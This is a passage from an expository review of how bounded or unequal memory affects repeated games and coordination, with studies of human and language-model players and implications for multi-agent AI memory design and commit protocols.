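P(y | H₀) = Σ P(y, H₁ | H₀),

where y is her move and the sum runs over all the older histories H₁. For example, suppose Ben remembers one round, and Ada counts the rounds in which both worked and shirks after every tenth. In the long run, both players get the same averages as if she shirked at random one time in ten after a round of mutual work.

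This result doesn't mean that a short record is safe, as Ben's rule about second offences shows. The equivalent short strategy also depends on Ben's strategy, and Press and Dyson note that Ada would have to play or simulate the game long enough to calculate it. If she starts without knowing which of several rules Ben follows, a longer memory may help her find out.

Success against one opponent also does not guarantee success in a population. *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulation of an evolving population with 164 strategies for the prisoner's dilemma. Players with long memories outperformed many strategies that do well in pairs. Some of the strategies trained for this setting evolved a "handshake", a pattern of moves by which copies recognise each other and resist invaders. This does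 not contradict the theorem, because survival in a population depends on how a strategy fares against its own copies as well as against others.

A player with a one-round memory can even exploit an opponent who remembers everything. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator, Press and Dyson give a strategy that cooperates with these probabilities:

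| Previous round | Probability of cooperating |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the opponent defected | 1/2 |
| Only this player defected | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Whatever the opponent does, this player's average gain over the mutual-defection payoff is three times the opponent's. The opponent's best reply is to cooperate every time, which gives this player about 3.73 and the opponent 1.91. A longer memory does not help the opponent change the three-to-one ratio. Refusing to cooperate hurts both players, and it benefits the opponent only if this player might respond by changing strategy.

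### When the limited player has the advantage

Gilboa and Samet (1989) found a similar reversal in *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*. One player can use any strategy, while the other must use a finite automaton that can get from any of its states to any other. The unlimited player has a dominant strategy, one that does best in the long run whichever automaton the opponent chose. Roughly, she learns how the automaton works and then plays the best reply. But the limited player can predict this and may exploit it to "blackmail" her.

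Suppose Ben uses such an automaton in the partnership. It works for two rounds, shirks in the third, and repeats this cycle as long as Ada keeps working. If she shirks, it shirks until she has worked for two rounds in a row, then restarts the cycle. Ada's best long-run reply is to work every round, which earns her (2 + 2 − 1)/3 = 1 a round. Ben gets (2 + 2 + 3)/3, or about 2.33, more than the 2 he would get if both always worked. The automaton would be useless to Ben if Ada refused to tolerate its shirking, but her dominant strategy is to give in. Ben benefits because he cannot adjust, much as Ada benefits in the email game if Ben is sure that she cannot count.

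The restriction on the automaton excludes strategies that punish a past move forever, which Fortnow and Whang call "vengeful" in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*. Fortnow and Whang allow every finite automaton but judge the unlimited player only after a finite "grace period" of learning. Under this weaker standard, she again has a strategy that works against all of them.

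However, learning can take a long time. In the prisoner's dilemma, an automaton with n states can defect until its opponent plays one particular sequence of n − 1 moves. Finding that sequence may take about 2ⁿ⁻¹ rounds, which is over a million for n = 21. Fortnow and Whang show that the time grows much more slowly in matching pennies, as a polynomial in n. In that game, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they don't, so the automaton cannot withhold a reward from an opponent who predicts its move.

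Matching pennies is a zero-sum game, so the limited player has no useful threat to make. Gilboa and Samet show that in such games the unlimited player can hold any finite automaton to its security level, the payoff it could guarantee even if the opponent knew its next move. A moderate advantage in memory helps much less. Ben-Porath (1993), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, finds that as both players' automata grow without limit, the value of a repeated zero-sum game approaches that of a single round, even if one automaton has, say, the cube of the other's number of states.

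An agent can also defend itself by randomising. In matching pennies, one that tosses a coin every round to choose its move breaks even on average without any memory, because its opponent has no pattern to learn.

### Punishers who coordinate out of sight

A third player creates a danger that randomising alone does not remove. *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory* (Bavly and Peretz, 2019) uses a three-player version of matching pennies. Ada chooses Top or Bottom, Ben chooses Left or Right, and Cleo chooses West or East. Cleo loses 1 if the result is Top–Left–West or Bottom–Right–East, and nothing otherwise.

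If Ada and Ben each toss their own coin, Cleo loses 1/4 a round on average whatever she does. If they could secretly coordinate to play Top–Left half the time and Bottom–Right the other half, she would lose 1/2. With full memory she can prevent this, because she also sees anything in past play that Ada and Ben could use to coordinate, so their next moves are independent given what she knows.

Ada and Ben can take advantage of Cleo's short record by following a long repeating pattern that always produces one of the two matched pairs. If her record is shorter than the pattern, it may give her no information about which pair comes next. Bavly and Peretz cite an earlier result by Peretz (2013) that, in some games, punishers can come close to perfect coordination even against a player whose record is several times as long as theirs. Giving one punisher enough duplicate actions creates such a game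 for any fixed multiple.

Their own theorem limits the damage if Cleo has the longest memory. Suppose she recalls m rounds and the others at most k. The average correlation between the punishers' moves is then at most proportional to k/m. With payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, a simple form of the bound says that they cannot push her below her one-round punishment level by more than about

2√(ln|A| × k/m),

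where |A| is the number of combinations of actions, which is 8 here. (The bound also allows a small error that vanishes as all the memories grow.) If Cleo's record is 100 times as long as theirs, this gives 0.29, which is no help, because perfect coordination would cost her only an extra 0.25. At 1,000 times it gives 0.09, and at 10,000 times 0.03. Real losses may be much smaller, since this is only an upper limit.

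To use a longer record, Cleo can store information about Ada's and Ben's earlier moves in the pattern of her own, but they see her moves and might use them to coordinate. The main technical work in Bavly and Peretz's proof is to construct a strategy that uses her advantage without helping them coordinate.

### Bets that a forgetful agent is sure to lose

An absentminded agent may also lose to a bookmaker who knows no more than it does. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent would accept one by one, although together they guarantee a loss. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, describes a set due to Hitchcock. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and someone tosses a fair coin. She wakes only on Monday if it lands heads, and on both Monday and Tuesday if it lands tails. On waking, she never knows the day or remembers waking before.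 She can win or lose these amounts:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday | −15 | +15 |
| Monday | +10 | −10 |
| Tuesday | asleep | −10 |
| Total | −5 | −5 |

The Sunday bet is fair. The waking bet also looks fair to Beauty if she is a "halfer", who still gives heads a probability of 1/2, and follows causal decision theory, counting only the bet in front of her. (A small change in the amounts would make her strictly prefer both bets.) A "thirder", who gives heads a probability of 1/3, refuses the waking bet. So does a halfer who follows evidential decision theory, because she assumes that accepting now means accepting on both days if the coin landed tails, which makes the bet worth −5 to her. Briggs (2010) proved that causal thirders and evidential halfers are both immune, but the proof assumes that Beauty has the same information every time she wakes.

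Conitzer drops that assumption. In his variant, Beauty always wakes twice. Monday's room is white or black, and a second coin decides whether Tuesday's is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. The bookmaker offers one bet beforehand and another in every white or black room. If she accepts them all, she loses 2 however the coins land. A causal decision theorist refuses the second bet, but an evidential one values it at +4 in a white room because she assumes that she would also accept it in a black room. Whether she would is open to question, since she can tell the two rooms apart.

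Philosophers still disagree about the lesson. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends the halfer position on the Sleeping Beauty problem and argues that causal decision theory is the wrong theory for it. In *Rational updating at the crossroads*, Milano and Perea (2024) apply the test to the absentminded driver. In their model, the driver is immune only if he updates his beliefs in one particular way when he reaches a junction.

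Suppose the driver plans to continue with probability 2/3 at each junction. Before he leaves, a bookmaker offers him a bet that wins 15 if he gets past the first exit and loses 22 if he doesn't. At every junction, the bookmaker offers a second bet, which loses 10 if he gets past the first exit and wins 21 if he doesn't. If the driver always puts his chance of getting past the first exit at 2/3, he accepts every bet. He then loses 5 if he gets past the first exit, because he accepts the second bet twice, and 1 if he doesn't. Under Milano and Perea's rule, he raises his estimate of that chance to 0.8 when he sees a junction and refuses the second bet. Their rule also leads him to continue with a probability of about 0.53, which lowers his expected payoff for the journey from 1.33 to 1.28.

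An agent that could fix its whole plan in advance would avoid all three traps, because it would see the combined loss before the first bet. An agent is most vulnerable if it considers each offer separately and keeps no record of what it has accepted.

### Shared interests remove the motive but not the mismatch

If players have exactly the same payoffs, none of them can gain at another's expense, so a partner with a better memory would use it to help. Suppose a mismatch in the email game cost both players 11. If Ada secretly kept count, then at a count of 1 she would expect to lose more from playing A than from playing B, so she would play B as planned.

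The players can still fail to coordinate. As Aumann and Sorin observe, the worse outcome of the High–Low game remains an equilibrium even though nobody gains from it. An outsider with other interests can also block a message, and in the version with shared losses, both players would then lose 11.

Two agents can fail to coordinate just because they remember different things. Suppose Ada and Ben meet every day at the market, until an announcement moves their meetings to the station for good. Ada remembers the announcement, but Ben's only record is the last ten days of announcements. On the eleventh day, he goes to the market while she waits at the station. She gains nothing from his lapse, and if she knows how long his record is, she can prevent it by repeating the announcement every ten days. If she doesn't know, she may keep waiting at the station, since nothing has changed from her point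 of view.

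## Experiments that vary the memory of people and language models

Researchers can make a screen the only useful record of earlier rounds and choose how many rounds it shows, although they cannot make people forget. A language model's memory is easier to control because, if the model starts afresh each round, its only information about earlier rounds is in its prompt, the text it receives.

Most experiments that vary players' memory use social dilemmas, such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which players have an incentive to defect. Coordination games lack that incentive, so these results are only indirect evidence about coordination.

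### Students who see up to four past meetings

In *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments* (2021), Ma, Zhang and colleagues had 368 university students play 150 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in groups of eight. Partners were anonymous and changed at random every round, so each student met each of the other seven about 21 times but could not recognise them. Before each choice, the screen showed what both players had done in their last L meetings with each other, where L was fixed for each session at a value from 0 to 4.

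With no record, cooperation fell to about 10 per cent. With any record, it dipped at first and then rose above 50 per cent. It was highest, at about 60 per cent, when students saw a record of two meetings. This was significantly higher than with none or with four, but the experiment doesn't establish that two is better than one or three.

Between 70 and 80 per cent of the students were conditional cooperators, who generally cooperated if the partner had done so in more than half of the meetings shown. Ma and colleagues explain the peak by two opposing effects. A longer record of pure cooperation makes a student less likely to betray the partner, but a defection does more damage in a longer record. In their model, a conditional cooperator who sees n cooperative moves by another conditional cooperator in L meetings cooperates with probability

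(n/L)^(αL) × (1 − σ^L),

where α is about 0.097 and σ about 0.30. After a spotless record, this gives 70 per cent for one meeting, 91 per cent for two and 99 per cent for four. If the partner defected half the time, it falls from 80 per cent for two meetings to 76 per cent for four. They chose α and σ to fit the same experiment, so the good fit is not an independent test of the explanation.

### Language models with records of up to 80 rounds

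In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models, varying the number of past rounds each could see from 0 to 80. Copies of the same model played each other for up to 500 rounds. The prompt contained the rules, the visible history, the 99 per cent chance of another round, and instructions to maximise long-run payoff and write out the reasoning before choosing.

They used four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. In the Public Goods Game, three players each keep a point or put it in a pool, which grows by half before they share it equally, so a contributor gets back only half of her own point. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each claim between 2 and 5. If the claims differ, the lower claimant receives the lower claim plus 2, and the higher claimant receives the lower claim minus 2. Each player therefore wants to undercut the other until both claim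 2. In the Trust Game, two players get 10 each if both cooperate and 4 each if both defect, but one of them can get 20 by defecting alone.

These are some of the cooperation rates, in per cent, by the number of rounds visible:

| Model and game | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 47.4 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 36.2 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Trust Game | 3.4 | 82.8 | 92.7 | 98.7 | 14.8 | 7.3 |
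| Gemma-3-12B, Trust Game | 1.4 | 0.1 | 51.2 | 44.9 | 20.4 | 9.5 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B, Public Goods | 3.8 | 90.0 | 82.6 | 71.3 | 64.5 | 45.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Public Goods | 2.9 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With no record, all seven models cooperated less than 15 per cent of the time in the Trust Game, and six of them did so in the Public Goods Game. These low rates match theory, as the students' did, because players who see no history cannot reward or punish. Cooperation rates varied more in the prisoner's dilemma, from 2.7 to 81.7 per cent.

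When models could remember only one round, they often cooperated either almost always or never. Every model cooperated at least 99 per cent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, while Gemma-3-12B always cooperated in the Traveler's Dilemma and never did in the Public Goods Game. One likely reason is that the last round is the only evidence players have, so they have no reason to switch between cooperating and defecting.

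Liu and colleagues report that, once models could see at least two past rounds, longer records reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, while cooperation stayed at 95 per cent or more in the other 10. However, one of those 10, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in the Trust Game, fell to 90.2 per cent with ten rounds visible. The size of the decline in the 18 combinations varied widely. In the Trust Game, increasing the record from two rounds to 80 reduced cooperation by only 3 percentage points for Mistral-7B but by 85 for GPT-OSS-120B. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated in every round as long as it could see at least one past round, so the effect of longer records on a model can depend on the game.

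Cooperation sometimes declined even with a short record. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B still cooperated 84.9 per cent of the time with three rounds visible, and most of its decline came between three and five rounds. Each setting had only three runs, and the results sometimes varied widely between runs with long records. All seven models are open models that predate the frontier systems of 2026, so these rates are little guide to how the newest models would behave.

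Liu and colleagues suggest that a stray defection provokes a retaliation, and that both then stay in the record the players see and provoke more retaliation. A longer record is more likely to contain a stray defection. If two players each defect by accident in 1 per cent of rounds, a record of two rounds has roughly a 96 per cent chance of containing no defections, while a record of 80 rounds has roughly a 20 per cent chance.

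They also counted words in 378,000 pieces of written reasoning. Words about risk and betrayal were about as common with 80 rounds as with two, while words about trust and mutual benefit became rarer, by 57 per cent in GPT-OSS-20B. This fits a loss of hope better than growing suspicion. But a player who has stopped cooperating also has less reason to write about cooperation, so the word counts alone cannot show whether the change in reasoning or the drop in cooperation came first.

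### Players with unequal records

When one player saw two rounds and the other 80, the player with the longer record cooperated less. In the Trust Game, Llama-4-Scout-17B cooperated 32.3 per cent of the time with the short record and 4.2 per cent with the long one. The gap was between 10 and 28 percentage points for all five models tested. However, the player with the short record was always player 1, and the two roles in this game have different payoffs, so the role may account for part of the gap.

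The Public Goods Game avoids this problem because all three players have the same payoffs. One GPT-OSS-20B agent with a two-round record contributed 37.7 per cent of the time, while its two partners with 80-round records contributed 5.0 per cent. The short memory made this agent more forgiving, which benefited its partners. Under the game's rules, these contribution rates give the agent about 0.86 a round and each partner about 1.19. The agent would have earned at least 1 a round by never contributing.

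Liu and colleagues say that distrust spreads from players with long records to the others. Two of the five models clearly fit that description. Mistral-7B groups contributed 76.3 per cent of the time when all three members had short records, 61.8 per cent when one had a long record and 56.0 per cent when two did. But in Llama-4-Scout-17B groups the rate rose from 82.6 to 88.7 and then 90.1 per cent over the same three cases, and fell to 45.8 per cent only when all three members had long records.

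### Replacing what the record contains

A long record differs from a short one in both length and content. To separate the two, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds in view in the Trust Game but replaced the older ones with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. These are the resulting cooperation rates, in per cent:

| Model | 80 real rounds | 10 real, 70 invented | 2 real, 78 invented | Only 2 rounds shown |
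|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.9 | 65.8 | 97.4 | 50.8 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 2.2 | 70.8 | 87.9 | 45.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.5 | 46.0 | 84.0 | 51.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4 | 26.4 | 36.3 | 28.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 34.8 | 32.7 | 45.4 | 37.8 |

Length alone therefore cannot explain the collapse. In the last two columns, the invented history produced more cooperation than showing nothing older than two rounds, so it did more than remove old grievances. The models seem to follow whatever good or bad pattern fills the record.

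A second version, in the Traveler's Dilemma, supports this for the more susceptible models. With only two real rounds, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 41.8 per cent of the time when the invented rounds were all cooperative, but 3.1 per cent when they mixed full cooperation with full defection. Mistral-7B's rates were 52.4 and 28.8 per cent. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round in both cases.

### Written reasoning and training

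Models that had to answer without writing out their reasoning often cooperated more. With 80 rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round of the Trust Game without reasoning and in 6.9 per cent of rounds when it reasoned. Liu and colleagues highlight this case because it is that model's largest effect. Across all 28 combinations at 80 rounds, cooperation was higher without reasoning in 17, the same in 7 and lower in 4. Some exceptions were also large, such as Gemma-3-12B in the Public Goods Game, which contributed 53.0 per cent of the time when it reasoned and never when it didn't.

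The results for three visible rounds look suspicious. Without reasoning, Gemma-3-12B never contributed with two or five rounds visible but contributed 79.2 per cent of the time with three, close to its 71.0 per cent with reasoning. Several other models show a similar jump at three rounds, possibly because results with and without reasoning were mixed up. The comparison at 80 rounds doesn't depend on the three-round results.

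Liu and colleagues then trained Mistral-7B on 1,751 examples of forward-looking reasoning selected from the Public Goods Game. With 80 rounds visible, the model's cooperation rose from 50.3 to 99.9 per cent in that game, from 34.8 to 100 per cent in the Trust Game and from 16.6 to 95.9 per cent in the Traveler's Dilemma. The gains in the other two games, which were not in the training data, suggest that the model learned something more general than the answer to one game.

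The trained model may simply have learned to cooperate, because 98 per cent of the reasoning that passed the filter for looking ahead ended in cooperation, although the filter ignored the action chosen. The model also played only against copies of itself, so the results do not show whether it would protect itself against a player who keeps defecting.

### A study in which one remembered step is too many

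Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), in *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*, found a decline at much shorter memory lengths. They placed 100 agents running on the commercial model Gemini 2.0 Flash in a two-dimensional space. At each step, an agent chose where to move and whether to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with everyone nearby. Its prompt included its last zero to three interactions with each neighbour and, in the main experiment, personality scores.

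| Past interactions shown | Cooperation with personalities | Cooperation without personalities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.9% | 96.2% |
| 1 | 26.0% | 83.4% |
| 2 | 13.9% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 7.8% | 50.9% |

This result need not contradict the other two experiments, in which some memory was much better than none, because "zero" memory means something different here. These agents always saw whether each neighbour was currently cooperating, so even with no history they had roughly the information that a one-round record gives a player in *The Memory Curse*. Allowing for this difference, both studies find that information beyond the latest move can reduce cooperation.

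The much steeper fall with personalities probably has several causes. Anxious or disagreeable agents defect more readily, and their defections enter everyone else's records. The program also flipped 3 per cent of choices at random. Even if everyone meant to cooperate, an agent with 17 neighbours would see at least one defection in about 40 per cent of steps, and a three-step record of the same neighbours would contain one about 79 per cent of the time. Agents could also leave, and those that expected defection did better alone because each agent lost a point in mutual defection, before an adjustment for distance. The average number of neighbours fell from 17.6 with no history to 2.5 with a history of three interactions.

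Hishiki and colleagues attribute the decline to the model's increasingly negative reading of its memory. An automatic rating of the sentences that mention the past, on a scale from −1 to 1, fell from 0.60 with no history to −0.24 with three interactions. The decline appeared within the first 30 steps, which they take as evidence that it comes from the model and not from a population that has already collapsed. However, half of the agents started as defectors, so even the earliest records gave the model real defections to describe negatively.

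### Why these results do not carry over directly

A repeated dilemma does contain a coordination problem. Suppose Ada and Ben's partnership has a 99 per cent chance of continuing after each round, so that it lasts 100 rounds on average, and that each can see whether the other worked. Each chooses at the start between grim trigger and always shirking. Their expected total payoffs are these, Ada's first:

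| | Ben uses grim trigger | Ben always shirks |
|---|---|---|
| Ada uses grim trigger | 200, 200 | −1, 3 |
| Ada always shirks | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Both players now want to match each other's strategy, and Ada should choose grim trigger if she thinks there is even a 0.5% chance that Ben will. Models with long records that settle into mutual defection are therefore stuck in a bad equilibrium, which they could have avoided at the start with very little trust in each other.

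They get there differently, though. In the partnership, Ada gains 1 by shirking for a round while Ben works. A temptation like this may start the spiral in a dilemma, and it gives Ben reason to read a lapse as exploitation and punish it. In the High–Low game, Ada has no such temptation, because she loses 2 by playing Low while Ben plays High. A lapse there is almost certainly a mistake, and if Ben answers it with Low, he is trying to match her, not punish her.

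A habit of following the record would also have different effects. Suppose Ada and Ben have played Low for a long time, and Ben always matches whichever action Ada has chosen more often in the rounds he can see. If she switches to High for good, she loses 1 each day until he follows, which takes 3 days with a five-round record and 41 days with an 80-round record. The same long record would protect High–High against a run of mistakes. On this reasoning, longer records should make both equilibria harder to leave, which is different from making cooperation decline.

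The Trust Game comes closest to testing this, because only one of its players can gain by defecting against a cooperator. The other gets 10 by cooperating with a cooperator and only 6 by defecting, so that player does best by matching the first player's choice. Cooperation still declined in six of the seven models, but one player with a reason to defect is enough to cause that.

### Naming conventions with five remembered meetings

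Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, used a game without any temptation to defect. Two agents drawn at random from a population of 24 each chose one of ten single-letter names. Both gained if the names matched and lost the same amount if they didn't. Each agent's prompt showed its last five meetings, including both choices and its score, but did not mention that the agent belonged to a population.

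Each population settled on one shared name. Those running on Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet took at most 15 population rounds, and those on the older Llama-2 took longer. Ashery and colleagues report that populations still reached agreement when the settings changed, including with up to 200 agents and with up to 26 names. A record of five meetings is thus enough for a group to form a convention without a central authority, much as in Young's model of populations that sample their recent past.

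Random pairing probably helped agents coordinate. In a version with two names, agents of one model kept a name after a first success 99.4 per cent of the time and switched after a first failure 97.3 per cent of the time. After a mismatch, a fixed pair that kept following this rule would tend to swap names and mismatch again, like Ada and Ben in the fictitious-play example. Agents who change partners can escape this cycle because the next partner may not have switched.

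In the two-name version, agents showed no preference at their first meeting but favoured one name by the third. After one particular pair of failures, they chose the name M 84.8 per cent of the time. When M and Q were swapped throughout the record, they chose Q only 45.1 per cent of the time, which shows that the names themselves affected the choice. The bias came from how the model used its record, so a test of single agents with no history would not have detected it.

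Ashery and colleagues also tried to overturn conventions by adding agents who always used a different name, once every existing agent's record held five successes with the established one. Above a critical number, these committed agents converted everyone else. The critical number was higher when the model favoured the established name.

Longer records should make ordinary agents harder to convert. If these agents follow the majority in their record and a quarter of the agents they meet are committed, then before anyone has converted, a five-meeting record would contain a majority for the new name about 10 per cent of the time. An 80-meeting record would contain one less than once in a million times. This prediction comes from a simple rule rather than from the experiment, and real agents may react more strongly to a few failures.

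The experiment shows that agents with short records can match names. Because all the names in this game were equally good, it doesn't show that the agents would find the better of two equilibria or accept the risk of playing B in the email game.

### A record that a model reads but does not use

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, show that a full record of past rounds may not be enough for players to coordinate, though they did not vary memory. In their version of the battle of the sexes, when both players choose the same option, the one who prefers it gets 10 points and the other gets 7. GPT-4, a model from 2023, played ten rounds with every earlier round in its prompt. Its partner alternated between the options, as people often do in this game. GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time, so they matched in only half the rounds.

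When Akata and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict its partner's next move, its predictions were correct from the fifth round onwards. When it had to make a prediction before each choice, it began to alternate as its partner did, and the two matched in 80 per cent of rounds. Requiring a prediction first also improved coordination with human partners in an experiment with 195 people. A longer record of past rounds would not have solved GPT-4's problem, because it already had the information and was failing to act on it.

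In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated again after its partner defected once, like the automaton in Aumann and Sorin's counterexample. But both players knew that the game would last ten rounds, and defecting in every round is an equilibrium of that game. When the prompt mentioned that other players sometimes make mistakes, GPT-4 started to cooperate again.

### Varying the record in a coordination game

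An experimenter could test how record length affects coordination itself by giving models the High–Low game, filling their records with rounds of Low–Low, and having one player switch to High. If the other player follows the majority in its record, it should take longer to switch when the record is longer. If it reasons like Aumann and Sorin's players, one unexpected High should be enough to make it switch, however long the record is. The experimenter could also start from High–High and add a few mistaken Lows to see whether long records also make the better equilibrium harder to disrupt.

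For the email game, the experiment with written tallies could be adapted to language models. Both players' prompts could explain that Ada's counter shows 17 whether her machine has sent 17 or 18 messages, while Ben's counter is exact. In a second condition, both counters would be exact. Dulleck's model allows Ben to play B from 17 upwards only in the first condition. If he never plays B in either condition, the result is still consistent with Dulleck's model, which allows that too. If he plays B at high counts in both, merged counts do not explain his willingness to take the risk.

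## Memory design for deployed AI agents

Developers rarely give an AI agent either perfect recall or a memory of exactly the last k rounds. A typical agent has a context window, the limited amount of text its language model can read at once. It may also have summaries, saved notes, or files that it shares with other agents. Each resembles a formal limit on memory, but none matches one exactly. The comparisons that follow are inferences from the definitions, not findings about particular products.

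### What each kind of memory resembles

An agent that drops its oldest text when the context window fills up has something close to bounded recall, but the window limits the amount of text rather than the number of rounds. If the window has room for 8,000 words of history and each round takes 200, the agent remembers 40 rounds. If a partner starts writing more and each round grows to 1,000 words, the agent remembers only eight. A partner can therefore push its own misconduct out of the agent's memory sooner by writing more, whereas Ada in the partnership game could only wait for hers to drop out of Ben's record.

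An agent that replaces old text with a summary is closer to a finite automaton. The summary is its state, and each new summary depends on the previous one and on what has happened since. Such an agent may lose the details of the last hour but keep the line "Ben missed a delivery in March" for a year. Unlike an automaton, which changes state by a fixed rule, a language model writes each summary afresh. After a few rewrites the line might become "Ben is unreliable", and the agent could no longer tell that there was only one offence. If two agents summarise the same events separately, they may end up in different phases of a strategy, like players who see private signals.

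Checking stored text for damage does not catch every error, because a statement can be intact and still be wrong, as Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. They also had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72 per cent of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in 88 per cent of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample contains no successful runs, so it cannot show how often agents ignore such evidence without harm. But more storage alone would probably not have prevented many of these failures.

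An agent whose sessions start empty resembles Bobble, the investment bot that cannot tell its trial from the real task. If every session begins with the same prompt, the agent is absentminded. The comparison no longer holds once the agent sees something that reveals which session it is in, such as a date or a customer's mention of yesterday's agreement. The customer may also remember every session and learn the agent's habits.

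Parallel copies of an agent resemble the team of selves from the theory of imperfect recall. Copies with identical prompts must all follow the same rule, which makes it easier for them to match but harder to divide work. If two such copies must split two jobs between them without communicating, their best option is to choose at random, which works half the time. Labelling them "copy 1" and "copy 2" solves the problem. The team model no longer applies if the copies serve different customers, because their payoffs then differ.

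A shared store is the closest of these to a public record, which can create common knowledge. But an agent knows what is in the store only if it reads it. An agent that last read the store at nine doesn't know about an entry written at ten, and the agent that wrote the entry doesn't know whether anyone has read it.

### Two agents that must both commit

Suppose a database agent wants to change the format of customer records, and a billing agent at another company has to switch to the new format at the same time. If both agents commit the change, meaning they make it permanent, each company gains 10. If neither commits, the old system stays in place and both companies get 0. If only one commits, its company pays 11 for repairs and the other gets 0. Only the database agent learns whether the new format is ready, and each message between the agents fails with probability 0.01. When the format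 is ready, the agents are in state b of the email game.

If the agents can exchange confirmations indefinitely, both may know that the format is ready, but each thinks it slightly more likely than not that its own last message failed. Neither ever commits, so the companies pay for no repairs, but each misses out on a gain of 10.

Suppose instead that both agents know the limit is one message. The database agent commits with 99 per cent confidence that the billing agent has received it. If the message arrives, the billing agent is certain that the database agent is committing. If the limit is two, the billing agent has to commit without knowing whether its confirmation arrived, and the database agent commits only if it receives that confirmation.

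In the third arrangement, the database agent writes "format ready, switch at noon" in a log that both agents can read, and checks that the entry is there. This confirms the entry but not that the billing agent has read it. If the billing agent tries to read the log only once and fails with probability 0.01, the log is no better than a single message. But the entry stays in the log, so the billing agent can try again.

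These are the results when the format is ready:

| Arrangement | Both commit | One commits alone | Database company's expected payoff | Billing company's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended confirmations | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| One message | 99% | 1% | 9.79 | 9.90 |
| One message and one confirmation | 98.01% | 0.99% | 9.80 | 9.69 |
| Log, one attempt to read | 99% | 1% | 9.79 | 9.90 |
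| Log, three attempts to read | 99.9999% | 0.0001% | 9.99998 | 9.99999 |

The last row assumes that the three attempts fail independently, but an outage that lasts until noon would make all three fail. If failures are independent, sending the same message three times without asking for confirmation works equally well. The log can also recreate the email game if the agents post receipts in it and each waits for a receipt for its own latest entry, since this leads to an open-ended exchange of confirmations.

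If one company owned both agents and each agent counted every repair as its own loss, the agents could coordinate even with open-ended confirmations, as in Morris and Shin's variant with shared losses. They could treat the first message as decisive and ignore the rest. But common ownership does not guarantee that they will. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, list wrong assumptions about what other agents know among the failures that can occur even when one organisation controls every agent.

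An agent can also misread a message that arrives. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, note that agents write messages in ordinary language with no fixed format, and that the meaning can drift between exchanges. If the billing agent misreads 5 per cent of the messages it receives and so does not commit, the chance that the database agent commits alone rises from 1 to about 6 per cent under the one-message limit, and the database company's expected payoff falls from 9.79 to 8.75. Repeating the message won't help if the agent misreads it the same way each time, but a fixed code for "ready" might.

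The agents also need to remember which actions they have committed. Wang and colleagues warn that an agent restored to an earlier checkpoint can repeat those actions, including payments. Conventional software catches repeats by giving each request an identifier, but a language model may word the repeated request differently, so an identifier derived from the wording may not match. The log could supply the identifier instead. If the change is entry 412, a second request to carry out entry 412 is a duplicate however the agent words it.

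### What a protocol can guarantee

The one- and two-message plans work well when messages fail at random, but an attacker could block the message a plan depends on and leave one agent to commit alone.

Varghese and Lynch's die-rolling protocol reduces this danger by making the cutoff random. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum explain the protocol using information levels. Every participant starts at level 0. It reaches level 1 when it has heard from everyone else, directly or indirectly, level 2 when it knows that everyone else has reached level 1, and so on. They prove that these levels measure depth of knowledge. A participant at level 3, for example, knows that everyone knows that everyone knows who was ready at the start.

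After R rounds, each participant commits only if everyone was ready and its own level is at least the number rolled on the R-sided die. Levels never differ by more than one, so the participants disagree only if the roll equals the higher level. Suppose R is 3, and lost messages have left the database agent at level 2 and the billing agent at level 1. Both commit if the roll was 1, only the database agent commits if it was 2, and neither commits if it was 3. An attacker who doesn't know the roll can therefore make them disagree at most one time in three.

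Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove that no protocol with R rounds can guarantee a chance of disagreement below 1/R, which improves the earlier bound of 1/(R + 1). This applies to protocols that never commit an unready change and always commit a ready one if every message arrives. An agent that hears nothing must commit with probability 0, and if every message arrives it must commit with probability 1. A chain of R steps connects these two cases. At each step, one agent cannot see the difference, so its probability of committing stays the same. The other agent's probability can differ from it by at most the chance of disagreement. Getting from 0 to 1 in R steps therefore requires a chance of disagreement of at least 1/R.

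Reducing the chance of failed coordination to one in a million takes a million rounds against an attacker, but only three repeated messages when failures are random and independent. In shared-memory systems that ensure at least one message gets through every round, the lower bound on this chance falls to a constant times 3⁻ᴿ, where R is the number of rounds. This bound allows for much better protocols but does not provide one.

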